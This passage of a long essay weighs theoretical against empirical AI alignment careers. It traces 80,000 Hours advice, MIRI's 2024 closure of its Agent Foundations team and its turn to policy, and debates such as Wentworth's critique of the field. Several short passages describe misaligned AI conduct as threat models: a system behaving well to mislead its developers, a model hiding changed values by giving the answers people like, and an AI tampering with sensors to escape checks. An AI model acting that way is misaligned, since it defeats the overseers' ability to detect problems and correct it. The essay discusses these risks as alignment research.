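The version online in 2026 still has the same entry, although MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team in 2024. 80,000 Hours has otherwise revised the list, removing Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and changing the heading from "Recommended organisations" to "Key organisations". The list now has ten organisations for empirical work, up from eight, and still has three for theory. The 2023 text also pointed aspiring theorists to a mentoring programme, now called the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, and said that some of its mentors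 focused on empirical research. The current version says that the mentors mainly focus on empirical research, and no longer mentions the programme in its advice on theory.

80,000 Hours still steers very strong mathematicians towards theory. But theory now makes up a smaller share of its advice, and is mostly of the kind ARC does.

| Guide | Recommended training | Named employers | Advice on theory |
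|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin and Harris, interview with Leike, March 2018 | Computer science and mathematics, then a machine-learning PhD | Mainly DeepMind | Worth doing but harder; MIRI's agenda probably calls for a PhD in logic |
| 80,000 Hours, Olsson's guide, November 2018 | Technical bachelor's degree or equivalent; no PhD | OpenAI, DeepMind, Google AI, Russell's centre, Ought, MIRI | None, beyond noting that some questions suit experiments better |
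| Todd, November 2021 | Machine-learning PhD | Ten organisations, including DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and MIRI | None separately; MIRI is "unconventional" |
| Rogers-Smith, 2022 | PhD for most research leads; none for contributors | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood; ARC and MIRI for theory | Worth testing for those who love it, but riskier |
| Ngo, May 2023 | Good mentor and coding skill; a PhD if it allows alignment work | None in particular | Among the three most promising directions, for people of exceptional ability |
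| 80,000 Hours, 2023 | Quantitative degree; PhD for most research leads | Eight organisations for empirical work; ARC, the Center on Long-Term Risk and MIRI for theory | Suits very strong mathematicians; few jobs |

### Faster feedback

Ngo told newcomers to look for work that gives them quick feedback. Rogers-Smith thought theorists could easily get lost in research that does nothing for alignment, because they have poor ways of telling when this has happened. The backflip experiment shows the advantage of empirical work, since a person could see from the video that the robot had learned something odd. This is a strong reason for beginners to choose experiments, because people learn to do research by noticing their mistakes.

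An experiment mostly shows whether a method works on the model being tested, not whether the method matters for alignment, so an empirical researcher can get clear results every week and still spend years on something irrelevant. Rogers-Smith quotes the safety researcher Rohin Shah, who saw people enter an area, spend a few minutes or hours considering why others worked on it, and then continue for years without asking how their own work would lead to a good outcome. Rogers-Smith similarly worried that engineers at AI companies could easily persuade themselves that their work was helping.

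Some theorists also get feedback quickly. Someone who proposes a solution to the diamond problem may hear a counterexample the same afternoon. The argument from feedback is therefore stronger against agent foundations, where it is often unclear what would refute an idea, than against theory in general.

### Experiments on the right kind of system

Experiments on current models are more useful if future systems resemble them. In 2016 that resemblance was a guess. By 2023 the most capable systems were large neural networks, which made the case for empirical work much stronger than when Leike made his choice.

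Early advice did not anticipate the move to language models. Olsson's guide recommended following the example of Ziegler, who spent weeks training networks to play simple games. Four years later, Rogers-Smith put language models first in his list of practice projects and said he probably wouldn't start with reinforcement learning. But the skills transferred easily, as Ziegler's own move to language models shows, and so did the idea of learning from people's choices. Nobody has yet applied logical induction to language models with comparable success, so experience with game-playing networks turned out to be more useful than a theory of ideal reasoners.

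The argument is limited because empirical work, as 80,000 Hours describes it, focuses on current techniques and those that developers might use very soon. No experiment on GPT-4 could show that a method would still work on a system much more capable than its developers and with reasons to deceive them. Soares and Fallenstein had that situation in mind when they argued for theory.

### More jobs and mentors

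There were more empirical jobs than theoretical ones. In early 2022, ARC, which 80,000 Hours named as the main employer of theoretical contributors, had two research staff and wanted to hire one or two more. Its theory team had three permanent members by the summer of 2023, and it paused hiring in January 2024. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that around 300 people worked on technical approaches to reducing existential risks from AI, though it thought the number could be anywhere from 76 to 536. By that estimate, ARC had about 1% of the field's researchers. It paid most people $150,000 to $400,000 a year.

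Although there were plenty of jobs, they weren't necessarily easy to get. The first drawback 80,000 Hours lists is a shortage of managers, which makes it hard to find a job anywhere in technical safety. Leike had said that places on machine-learning PhDs were extremely competitive, partly because so many professors had left for industry. Ngo thought that alignment as a whole was short of mentors and that most of the best ones worked on other subjects. None of the guides compares the number of applicants with the number of openings, which candidates need to know. A very good mathematician who was an average programmer might have had better odds at ARC than at Anthropic.

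The number of jobs also reflects what companies and funders chose to pay for. It gives people who need a salary a good reason to prefer empirical work, but it is not much evidence about which research is more valuable.

Leike said in 2018 that people with a PhD in machine learning would have no trouble finding a comfortable, well-paid job if they left safety research. That made a mistaken career choice less harmful for them than for a specialist in logic.

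### Quicker entry

Ziegler prepared for OpenAI in six weeks, but he was already a strong programmer, had started a machine-learning PhD at Stanford, and had advice from the person who led the team he wanted to join. A mathematician who had written little code would have taken far longer. The quick route led to contributor jobs, and 80,000 Hours and Rogers-Smith still saw a PhD as the normal path for people who wanted to set the direction of research.

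By 2023 Leike had changed his mind about that path. Now at OpenAI, he said in another 80,000 Hours interview, quoted in a reader's comment on Todd's review, that he didn't know whether people starting a PhD would have enough time. His new advice was "You should just go work on the problem now." 80,000 Hours disagreed in its 2023 review. It thought AI might transform society by the end of the 2030s, but that timelines should make little difference to whether someone did a PhD, because fit mattered more and students could do useful research during the degree.

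This disagreement mattered more for theorists than for engineers, because theory offered few jobs to people without a PhD. If Leike was right, many aspiring theorists would finish training too late, while engineers could start almost immediately.

However, finding out whether one likes theory takes less time. Rogers-Smith's trial takes about 100 hours, half of Olsson's minimum for learning to write and debug machine-learning algorithms.

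### Where the advice came from

The six guides do not give six independent opinions. Olsson and Leike each worked for a company that built machine-learning systems. Rogers-Smith copied some passages from other researchers, most of whom worked on machine learning, and 80,000 Hours relied heavily on him. The largest funder of 80,000 Hours was Open Philanthropy, which had decided in 2016 that MIRI's research was unlikely to be worth a large investment.

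None of this makes the advice wrong, and AI's development since 2018 has mostly supported it. But this does help explain why the advice on theory is so thin. Only Rogers-Smith and 80,000 Hours wrote at length about how to become a theorist. Rogers-Smith said he didn't know how, and 80,000 Hours based its article largely on his guide.

Machine learning was soon challenged as the default. In June 2022, tlevin's *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* urged more young people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, to go into technical safety. tlevin withdrew this conclusion in May 2023 because policy work now seemed more likely to succeed than before, and alignment research less so. tlevin now thought most people starting out should work on AI governance, unless they had outstanding talent for alignment research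 or were a very strong fit for something else.

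## 2021–2024: MIRI closes its Agent Foundations team and turns to policy

MIRI's leaders came to the same view as tlevin in 2023, with less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hope that governments would step in. They reorganised the institute accordingly, and the Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024.

### Two years without a main project

After MIRI's leaders gave up on the 2017 research directions, they had no replacement. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, debating with other researchers and writing up why it was so worried. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he didn't "actually see a way out through hard work alone". MIRI kept supporting agent foundations on a small scale, but it made no effort to expand the team, which stayed the same size.

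MIRI also helped set up a shared office for Redwood Research and other AI safety groups. It liked Redwood, and often told researchers and engineers to apply there if they didn't obviously suit its own "unusual and constrained research niches". That was probably good advice for most of them, and it meant that the main organization working on agent foundations was sending technical people to an employer that ran experiments.

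### New leaders and new priorities

In October 2023 MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, who had handled much of its daily management for years, was now chief executive, having started on trial in February and taken over officially in June. Soares became president and Yudkowsky chair of the board. Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he hadn't seen many hopeful paths. Growing awareness of AI had since opened up political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them. MIRI wrote that technical research was "no longer our top priority, at least for the foreseeable future".

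The three men disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a budget to fund the work he preferred. MIRI also hired Lisa Thiergart to manage research and Gretta Duleba to manage communications. Thiergart had worked in machine-learning labs and spent eight months in the mentoring programme now called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. Duleba had led engineering teams on Google Maps before becoming a relationship counsellor.

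MIRI took longer to change how it described itself. At the end of November, Bourgon (2023) told a group of US senators in *Written statement* that MIRI studied "the technical challenges involved in making smarter-than-human AI systems safe".

In the January update, MIRI said it would try to get the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explain the danger to a wide audience, and continue a portfolio of research, which it expected to be its lowest priority. In May MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy with the objective "Shut it Down", and confirmed that it now ranked technical governance research above alignment research. Technical governance means working out the technical side of regulation, such as how inspectors could tell what a data centre is doing.

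MIRI had changed course before. In 2000 its founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to build communities of people who cared about such risks. By its own account, agent foundations was its main focus only from 2013 until its engineering programme began in 2017, a shorter period than many PhDs. MIRI considers this flexibility a virtue and writes that it should drop any belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong, though much of the burden of these changes falls on its staff.

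### Why MIRI thought the research would come too late

The case against continuing with theory depends on whether alignment research would be ready before someone builds AI smarter than people.

In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, but one researcher answered 52, and the majority answered less than ten. Everyone in the poll worked at MIRI, so it is better evidence of why MIRI acted as it did than of when AGI will arrive. AI has since advanced quickly enough that nine years does not look too short.

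In 2017, MIRI had been much less sure that AGI would come so soon. The median answer fell within the 20-year period for which Open Philanthropy's advisors had most doubted MIRI's research. MIRI attributed the change partly to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which some of its staff found more impressive than they had expected. Those staff also thought it more plausible that AI able to destroy the world would need few or no new ideas.

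MIRI had no comparable figure for how long alignment would take. It judged that people understood far less than they needed to, and that little progress had been made "relative to what's required", including by MIRI. It thought most other alignment researchers were either working on questions other than the central difficulty or assuming that difficulty away. Its pessimism therefore covered empirical research too, and isn't a reason to move from theorems to experiments.

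The argument from time still applies most strongly to theory. A theorist who proves something useful about ideal reasoners then has to show how it applies to neural networks before a company can adopt it. In 2014 Soares expected early theory to help even if smarter-than-human systems were only ten years away. With perhaps nine years left, he no longer expected this.

A reader of the January update objected that conceptual progress does not arrive at a steady rate. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the main ideas of special relativity but did not take the final step, which Einstein took in the same year as several other breakthroughs. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions,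 and thought their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. The reader wanted more people to develop their own approaches and worried about the push towards policy and existing research agendas.

The examples from physics are all successes, and many more confused problems have stayed confused. Agent foundations has also had a sudden advance, logical induction, but nobody has used it to make an AI system safer. Still, the reader was right that a small group with a shared outlook is a poor sample. MIRI's slow progress is good evidence about its own approach but weaker evidence about untried ones.

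Another reader, who had been arguing with MIRI since at least 2011, thought it had once been overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly and was probably now overconfident that nobody could. This reader put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI at about 50%, which they considered more than enough to justify a pause. On this view, someone can support a pause without giving up on research. At least one person at MIRI linked the two positions more closely, writing in the same discussion that without the premise that alignment would come too late, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

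MIRI's pessimism may also have affected how many people tried. One commenter complained that it had demoralised many motivated young people who might have worked on the problem. Another, also demoralised, replied that MIRI should do what it thought would work and shouldn't pretend in order to keep others trying. That reply seems right. But newcomers should notice that MIRI's view rests largely on judgement, since Soares and Yudkowsky had no measure of how much work remained that a student could check.

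A third suggestion came from a commenter who thought someone should try an alignment training programme about as long as a bachelor's and a master's degree combined, or five to six years, before giving up. By MIRI's median estimate, a student who began a six-year programme in late 2023 would have about three years left to use the training.

### Why MIRI put more hope in governments

MIRI had long considered an international halt so hard to arrange that it had much more hope for technical research, even though little of that research had succeeded. It changed its mind because of how people reacted in 2023. In March, Yudkowsky wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, enforced by international agreement. Harlan Stewart of MIRI's communications team reported that the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week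 and prompted a question at a White House press briefing. MIRI noticed that many people with no background in AI responded quite reasonably.

Researchers and companies took the risk more seriously too. Deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke publicly about it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon was one of sixteen participants at the Senate forum in December, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking them how likely they thought a doomsday was. MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

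MIRI wrote that its policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but chose them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

The evidence from 2023 was about attention, which has broadly grown since then without producing a treaty. *Announcing* (2026), MIRI's June newsletter, quotes Senator Bernie Sanders telling a forum in April that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. It also reports that Anthropic thought having the option to slow or pause frontier AI development would be good for the world. By the autumn MIRI could point to calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees, but governments have not agreed to a halt.

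MIRI's move to policy rests on both pessimism about research and hope that governments might halt AI development, and someone weighing a career may share only one of these views. Pessimism about research is no particular reason to move into policy without that hope, and someone who has only the hope might expect a halt to give theorists more time. Even someone who holds both views has to compare the chance that research succeeds with the chance of a halt, and MIRI considers both very small. A mathematician who would be poor at persuading officials might reasonably favor research.

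### Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had just hired to manage its research, was among those who disagreed with the new order of priorities. A footnote to the January update gives her view that MIRI could contribute to communications and policy in the short term, but that its greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term was in research. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and to hire more empirical researchers.

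But she did not want it to carry on as before. She proposed moving towards technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards, and using MIRI's experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for it. She thought scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies lacked strong technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, for why AI was risky, and that MIRI was perhaps uniquely able to supply them. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from influencing the companies and building agreement among researchers than from regulation.

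Those three years are nearly over, and her doubts about quick success with regulation look justified. MIRI adopted part of her proposal. In early 2024 it set up a technical governance team, which began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett and was meant to grow to five to eight people by the end of the year. Its tasks included finding weaknesses in AI companies' safety policies and answering governments' requests for comment. Her footnote also included agent foundations in the new strategy, as a source of ideas for regulators, but MIRI did not adopt that part.

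### The team leaves

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI praised the team's work as "stellar". But as AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes", and had turned to other priorities.

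So MIRI closed the team because it thought too little time was left for the research. It did not announce a flaw in the research or a better theory, and the newsletter does not assess particular results. Lack of money was not the reason either. MIRI (2024) expected to have $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years, and postponed a fundraiser because it didn't urgently need one. It expected to spend $5.6 million that year and could have afforded to keep some theorists.

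MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus, which is close to what Thiergart had proposed. They also considered making it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, as they had done with AI Impacts, a small organisation that studies the future of AI. A fiscal sponsor lends a project its charitable status and handles its donations. MIRI's only explanation for its decision was that parting ways "made the most sense".

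Abram Demski writes more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI "eliminated" the team. He wrote the post a little over a month after losing his job. The discussions that led to the closure, followed by grant applications and a job search, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had no new funding yet, but had mostly decided to stop worrying about it for the moment and get back to work. He had also set up a page where readers could pay him directly. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest monthly tier to make up a salary.

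The break was harder on Demski than MIRI's polite announcement suggests, but some supporters thought it was for the best. One had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that this kind of theory might be critical and that people should have it ready in case AI systems could one day help finish it. After talking to the team, the supporter decided not to publish the letter. A separate organisation could raise its own money and choose its own agenda, without depending on managers who had lost hope in the work. It might also attract donors who disliked MIRI's politics.

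The team's position had been weak for some time before it closed. It had depended on the confidence of Soares and Yudkowsky, and by late 2023 both thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, according to another footnote to MIRI's January update. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. This view left the team little purpose, though it was not MIRI's official position because others there had more hope.

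### What would a halt be for?

Readers of the June newsletter quickly objected that a pause in AI development is valuable because people can use the extra time, most obviously to solve alignment. One commenter couldn't see why MIRI, of all organisations, would refuse even to act as fiscal sponsor for research on problems it thought someone had to solve. If the plan was to wait for people with enhanced intelligence, those people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to build on. Another commenter saw little point in delaying AI by a year if nobody did useful alignment research in that year, and proposed maximising the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of new insights.

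MIRI's own aims seem to support the objection, because they require someone to do the work that changes what humanity knows. In the January update, MIRI wanted a halt to last until humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, had "drastically changed". Stewart described the goal as a halt long enough for the world to find "some realistic path forward".

A member of MIRI's staff replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, expected to sponsor more, and was open to any promising project, whether or not it would need a pause to be useful. The staff member thought it was good that agent foundations research existed, but said MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves. The staff member thus accepted the objection in general but not for agent foundations, and didn't explain what would have been wrong with fiscal sponsorship.

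The commenter's multiplication shows where the two sides differ. Let *R* be the rate of research compared with today's, *T* the years left if nobody intervenes and *D* the length of a halt. The total amount of research done in time is then *R* × (*T* + *D*). Suppose that *T* is 9, as in MIRI's poll, and that a solution needs 60 years of research at today's rate:

- If the number of theorists doubles and there is no halt, they do 18 years' worth of work, which is less than a third of what they need.
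- If their number stays the same, they need a halt of 51 years.
- If their number doubles and governments also agree to a halt, it needs to last only 21 years.

With these figures, MIRI is right that a halt matters more than extra researchers, who would fail without one. But extra researchers would shorten the necessary halt from 51 years to 21, which governments would probably find much easier to accept. If a solution needed only 15 years of work, doubling the number of researchers would be enough without a halt. All this assumes that twice as many people make progress twice as fast, and that insights add up steadily. The reader who brought up Einstein would deny the second assumption.

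Soares and Yudkowsky could answer that people of ordinary intelligence would contribute almost nothing, however long they have. That view is consistent, but it requires a halt to last until enhanced people exist and have grown up or finished training. In the discussion of the January update, one reader thought this would take decades or generations, while others expected gene editing to work sooner. A mathematician who finds human enhancement far-fetched can still agree with MIRI that governments should stop AI development, but conclude that theoretical work is worth doing.

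The objection is stronger for someone starting now than it was for MIRI. Few organisations were prepared to argue publicly for a halt, and MIRI had a famous spokesman, so it may have been right to spend its money campaigning for one. But theorists take years to train, so if governments agreed to a halt and nobody had studied the subject in the meantime, the first years of the halt would be taken up with training them.

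### Research at MIRI at the end of 2026

The research page on MIRI's website lists technical governance first. It describes alignment research as MIRI's major focus for most of its history but "now a fairly small part" of what it does, and lists the paper *Logical Induction* under past work.

The governance team's main product is a proposed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes limits on the scale of AI training and on certain kinds of AI research. The treaty is meant to halt dangerous advances in AI while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. In a related study, the team compared four ways governments might handle AI on course to surpass people, and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

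Much of the remaining work is about whether such an agreement could be enforced, and MIRI lists a series of studies on this on the team's blog. One is about limiting the connections between AI chips so that inspectors can verify that the chips are not training a model. Large training runs need many chips to exchange data constantly, while a finished model can run with far less traffic between them. Others cover whether a country could hide a training run by spreading it over many sites, and how to stop information leaking from a data centre that inspectors don't trust.

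A December 2025 post estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing model may be falling by a factor of 60 each year, much faster than many people had expected. If so, a cap on computing power that rules out a model today would allow an equally capable one next year. The estimate is uncertain, but it helps explain why the proposed agreement restricts research as well as the size of training runs.

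Some of this would suit a person with theoretical training. One of the team's papers, for example, examines what tests of AI systems can establish. A test can show that a system has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may have failed to elicit it. Logicians are familiar with this kind of reasoning. Most of the topics, though, require knowledge of chips, security or international agreements, not mathematical results such as Löb's theorem.

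The team is also small and hard to join. It ran a fellowship in summer 2026, partly to find new members, and has no plans to repeat it in the near future. MIRI's *Recommendations for People Getting into Technical AI Governance Research* (2026) instead offers reading lists for roughly the first couple of dozen hours of study after an introductory AI safety course. In it, MIRI notes that promising fellowship applicants have usually already spent significant time on the subject, and invites researchers to get in touch. Going into 2026, MIRI was mainly hiring for communications.

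MIRI has not told mathematicians in general to take up alignment research or to avoid it. On its research page, it describes such work as extremely unlikely to succeed in time, which would put most people off. Yet some of its own staff advised Demski to continue with agent foundations after he lost his job. A former head of its communications team, who left early in 2026 to study alignment full-time, also pointed out that MIRI doesn't want to halt AI forever and so will eventually need a technical solution. The advice to Demski is a poor guide for beginners, because he was already one of the few experts in his subject and would have lost far more specialised knowledge by changing to another than a student would.

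## 2021–2026: The arguments for theory careers, and the replies

In 2022, two years before MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team, Soares, one of the team's two sponsors, gave good reasons for putting many more people on that kind of research. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he went through about a dozen plans for aligning AI and asked whether each would solve the hardest part of the problem if everything went as its supporters hoped. He thought most would not. In the previous post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he had explained that he was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the parts he considered central, not because alignment was extraordinarily hard.

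### Whether findings carry over

Soares thought the hardest part of alignment was what he called the "sharp left turn", the point at which a system's abilities start to work far outside anything its training covered. He saw no reason to expect its good behaviour to extend as far. He added that much of the new ability might not even come from training, just as people get many of their abilities from culture and textbooks rather than from their genes.

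Soares tested plans on the deliberately simple goal of building an AI that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define, since it is carbon atoms bonded in a regular lattice, but he thought nobody had any idea how to train a system that would still pursue it after the turn. A plan to make AI truthful has to solve the same problem with a much vaguer goal. He had a similar doubt about training a second network to report what the first one knows. He imagined scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. By the time primates arrive, the scientists can decode what an animal sees. Then one species invents language and topology, and the scientists' tools can't follow its thoughts.

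Yudkowsky makes the more general argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay last updated in May 2025:

1. If a misaligned system is powerful enough to kill everyone, its developers don't get a second attempt.
2. They therefore have to train and test systems at a lower level of ability, where they can survive their mistakes.
3. Whatever they teach a system there has to hold at the higher level, where it has options it never had before.
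4. Some problems appear only on the way up. A system has to be fairly capable before it behaves well on purpose to mislead its developers. If this problem is typical in when it appears, about half of the others first appear later still.

Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could produce some of these problems early, in the laboratory. That would help to the extent that they foresaw all the dangerous problems, produced them, and found fixes that still worked on the stronger system.

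This is a serious argument against relying on experiments, but the case for theory also requires believing that people can work out what such a system would be like before anyone has seen one. Yudkowsky offers little encouragement on that point. He reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down, and he thinks a billion dollars spent on the field would produce mostly noise.

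The best reply draws on the history of AI. When Wentworth made a related complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher Leo Gao compared it to how an older generation of language and vision researchers had talked about neural networks. They said the networks only imitated the surface of language, so making them larger was no progress towards intelligence. Gao recalled that when GPT-2 wrote an article about unicorns, nobody could tell whether this was a first step towards general AI, as it turned out to be, or an amusement that people would soon forget. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* criticises ARC's mathematics on similar grounds, arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often from "dumb hacks", so progress in aligning it probably will too.

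Another commenter quoted the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who pointed out in 2017 that people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics and steam engines before they had thermodynamics. The steam engine example can also support the opposite view. Early boilers exploded and engineers learned from the explosions, but Yudkowsky argues that if a powerful enough AI failed, nobody would be left to learn from it.

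So far the experimenters have the stronger case, supported by the improvement in alignment that Windows on Theory reported in 2026. But that improvement was in systems whose mistakes people can survive, so it doesn't test Yudkowsky's third step. People who expect AI to improve gradually will see each new model as partial evidence about the next one, while those who expect a sharp turn will see very little evidence in any of them.

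### Confused concepts

Demski's reason for continuing with theory, given in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, is that the bottleneck in AI safety is still confusion about many of the relevant concepts, such as human values. This reason does not depend on a sharp turn. When a reader asked whether tiling meant something like making a very accurate copy, Demski answered that an AI might change almost everything about itself and preserve only what matters for safety. As with Deep Blue, nobody could predict in detail what it would do, so people would have to understand its goals to trust it.

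A company can't tell whether a model's values have survived an upgrade just by asking both versions the same thousand moral questions and counting the answers that changed. The new version may answer differently because it knows more, while a model that has acquired other aims may give the same answers because it knows what people like to hear. Asking more questions won't help until someone defines what it would mean for the values to be the same.

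One reply came from Stuart Armstrong, a theorist who had changed his mind. He worked on how a system should extend what it has learned about people's wishes to situations its training never covered. In an email that Soares published, Armstrong said that philosophy and mathematics had been useful for this but had, perhaps temporarily, run their course. He and his colleagues had turned to image classifiers. They used pictures of faces with a word written on them. In the labelled pictures the word always matched the expression, but the unlabelled ones included mismatches, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. The program had to detect that either the face or the word could explain the labels, and then ask a person about the unclear cases. Armstrong believed he understood the problem much better after this work.

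Soares thought the method was worth having but shallow. Asking about unclear cases helps developers point a system at the right concept, but he worried that they couldn't make a very capable system pursue any chosen concept. I agree with Armstrong on the narrower point that experiments can clarify a concept, since his did. However, he ran them after many years of theory, so his experience is not much evidence that a newcomer could skip the theory.

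Other critics think theorists were confused because they had nothing to test their ideas against. One reader of Wentworth's post called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" because it sometimes assumes unlimited computing power or a strict boundary between an agent and the world. Someone else replied that machine learning makes such assumptions too. For example, its textbooks prove that a large enough neural network can approximate practically any function, without limiting the network's size. They added that agent foundations researchers were the ones trying to remove the boundary. This is a fair defence of idealisation, but the theorem about neural networks doesn't tell anyone how to train one, and Dewey had much the same worry about theories of ideal reasoners.

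Another criticism is that theorists can be too stubborn. They disagree about what the hard parts of alignment are, and Christiano once published a list of 27 points about Yudkowsky's views. One commenter concluded that most people's picture of the problem must be wrong, and that a researcher who sticks to a wrong picture can spend years on an irrelevant question or a doomed approach. The commenter guessed that such stubbornness had done about as much damage in alignment as a taste for easy problems, and pointed to how many of the leading researchers' agendas from 2018 had made little progress. Another reader quoted Conor Leahy, an AI safety entrepreneur, who thinks that people who reason abstractly for long stretches go wrong unless they keep checking their ideas against the world.

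### Wentworth's post-mortem

Wentworth thought the taste for easy problems was the bigger failing, and he tried to explain where it came from. *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he posted in December 2024, opens with the joke about the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that's where the light is. Wentworth had hoped that alignment researchers would settle on shared methods and then move much faster. He now considered that hope "basically dead", because most of them had settled on easy problems instead. He did not try to prove this, and referred readers who disagreed to other posts, including Soares's.

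Wentworth's main explanation is a story about two new computer science graduates who each spend a few months on alignment. Alice tries to get AI systems to report what they know. She comes to understand why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets some small results and feels he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. After many such cases, the field is mostly people like Bob, though nobody has done anything dishonest. Wentworth pointed out that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

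A company can reach the same result in another way. Its chief executive wants to win the race to general AI and also needs a safety strategy. He consults two experts, one who thinks racing is incompatible with safety and one whose views leave some room for racing, and adopts a version of the second expert's views.

Wentworth also described a reflex of turning away from a hard problem and justifying it afterwards. In his example, Carol is studying the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so nobody would know anything had gone wrong. She wonders for a few seconds whether one could manage without trustworthy sensors, can't see where to start, and goes back to something easier. She then tells herself that the easier work may be a useful step, or that future AI systems may do the hard part. Yudkowsky is harsher in *AGI Ruin*,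 where he writes that almost everyone in the field is there to tackle problems "on which they can appear to succeed".

Wentworth proposed recruiting different people. He blamed effective altruism student clubs for bringing in ordinary science undergraduates, and thought the hard problems needed someone with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, though not necessarily the title, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. Physicists he had met, for instance at the theory conference ILIAD, tended to see ways to start on problems where other people saw none. He wanted many more of them, in a community largely separate from the existing field. When a reader asked why he wanted physicists in particular, he said it was mostly because they know so much applied mathematics. People usually get started on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already understand.

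Some evidence supports his account of recruitment. One commenter reported that the introductory course run by BlueDot, which trains many newcomers to AI safety, had dropped its module on agent foundations. Three-fifths of BlueDot's short course on why alignment is difficult dealt with training models on human or AI feedback. A mathematician who might have liked theory could finish such a course without encountering any.

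But Wentworth got some of the facts wrong. Someone from MATS, the mentoring programme for alignment researchers, replied that undergraduates made up only about 20% of its participants over roughly the last four rounds. About half of those it accepted were working professionals. Of its six main sources of applicants, personal recommendations ranked first and student groups last.

Others criticized the story itself. One commenter thought Alice might have given up too early. The commenter argued that a strong enough theoretical result can rule out a whole class of solutions, but nobody had one against the approaches in Wentworth's examples, and a plan that looks hopeless at the first obstacle may still work with enough patching. Gao said that most work in any field is poor and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth agreed, but thought alignment was worse off because its poor work was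 also its most popular. Gao replied that popularity had been just as bad a guide in AI generally, since many academics disliked GPT-2 and the paper on how language models improve with scale went almost unnoticed when it came out.

The two of them then found they agreed about interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Wentworth thought most of that research was poor too, but said the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as seemed to be left. This is a large concession, because interpretability is mostly experimental. He objects that it will come too late, and MIRI's leaders gave up on theory for the same reason.

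Readers were still divided a year later, when LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, reviewed the best posts of 2024. One reviewer gave it −4 points, arguing that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible prioritisation and that about 80% of the post amounted to complaining that other researchers didn't share his taste for physics. Another gave it +4 and praised its idea that researchers flinch from hard problems, but thought people could also do excellent work by following their curiosity. This reviewer would rather treat alignment as a science to develop than as one big problem to solve, which is a more comfortable approach for a mathematician.

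I think Wentworth is right about the incentive, but it proves less than he wants. Funders can see results but not impact, so results will attract money whether or not they matter. This gives a newcomer a reason not to be impressed by the size of the experimental field, but not a reason to think well of theory.

### What a physicist should do next

One commenter, a physics doctoral student, seemed to be exactly the recruit Wentworth wanted. The student had already persuaded a research institute to pay them to solve physics problems and was worried about AI, but had no idea how to start. Their only lead was MATS, which they feared would mean more research on problems chosen because they were easy to work on.

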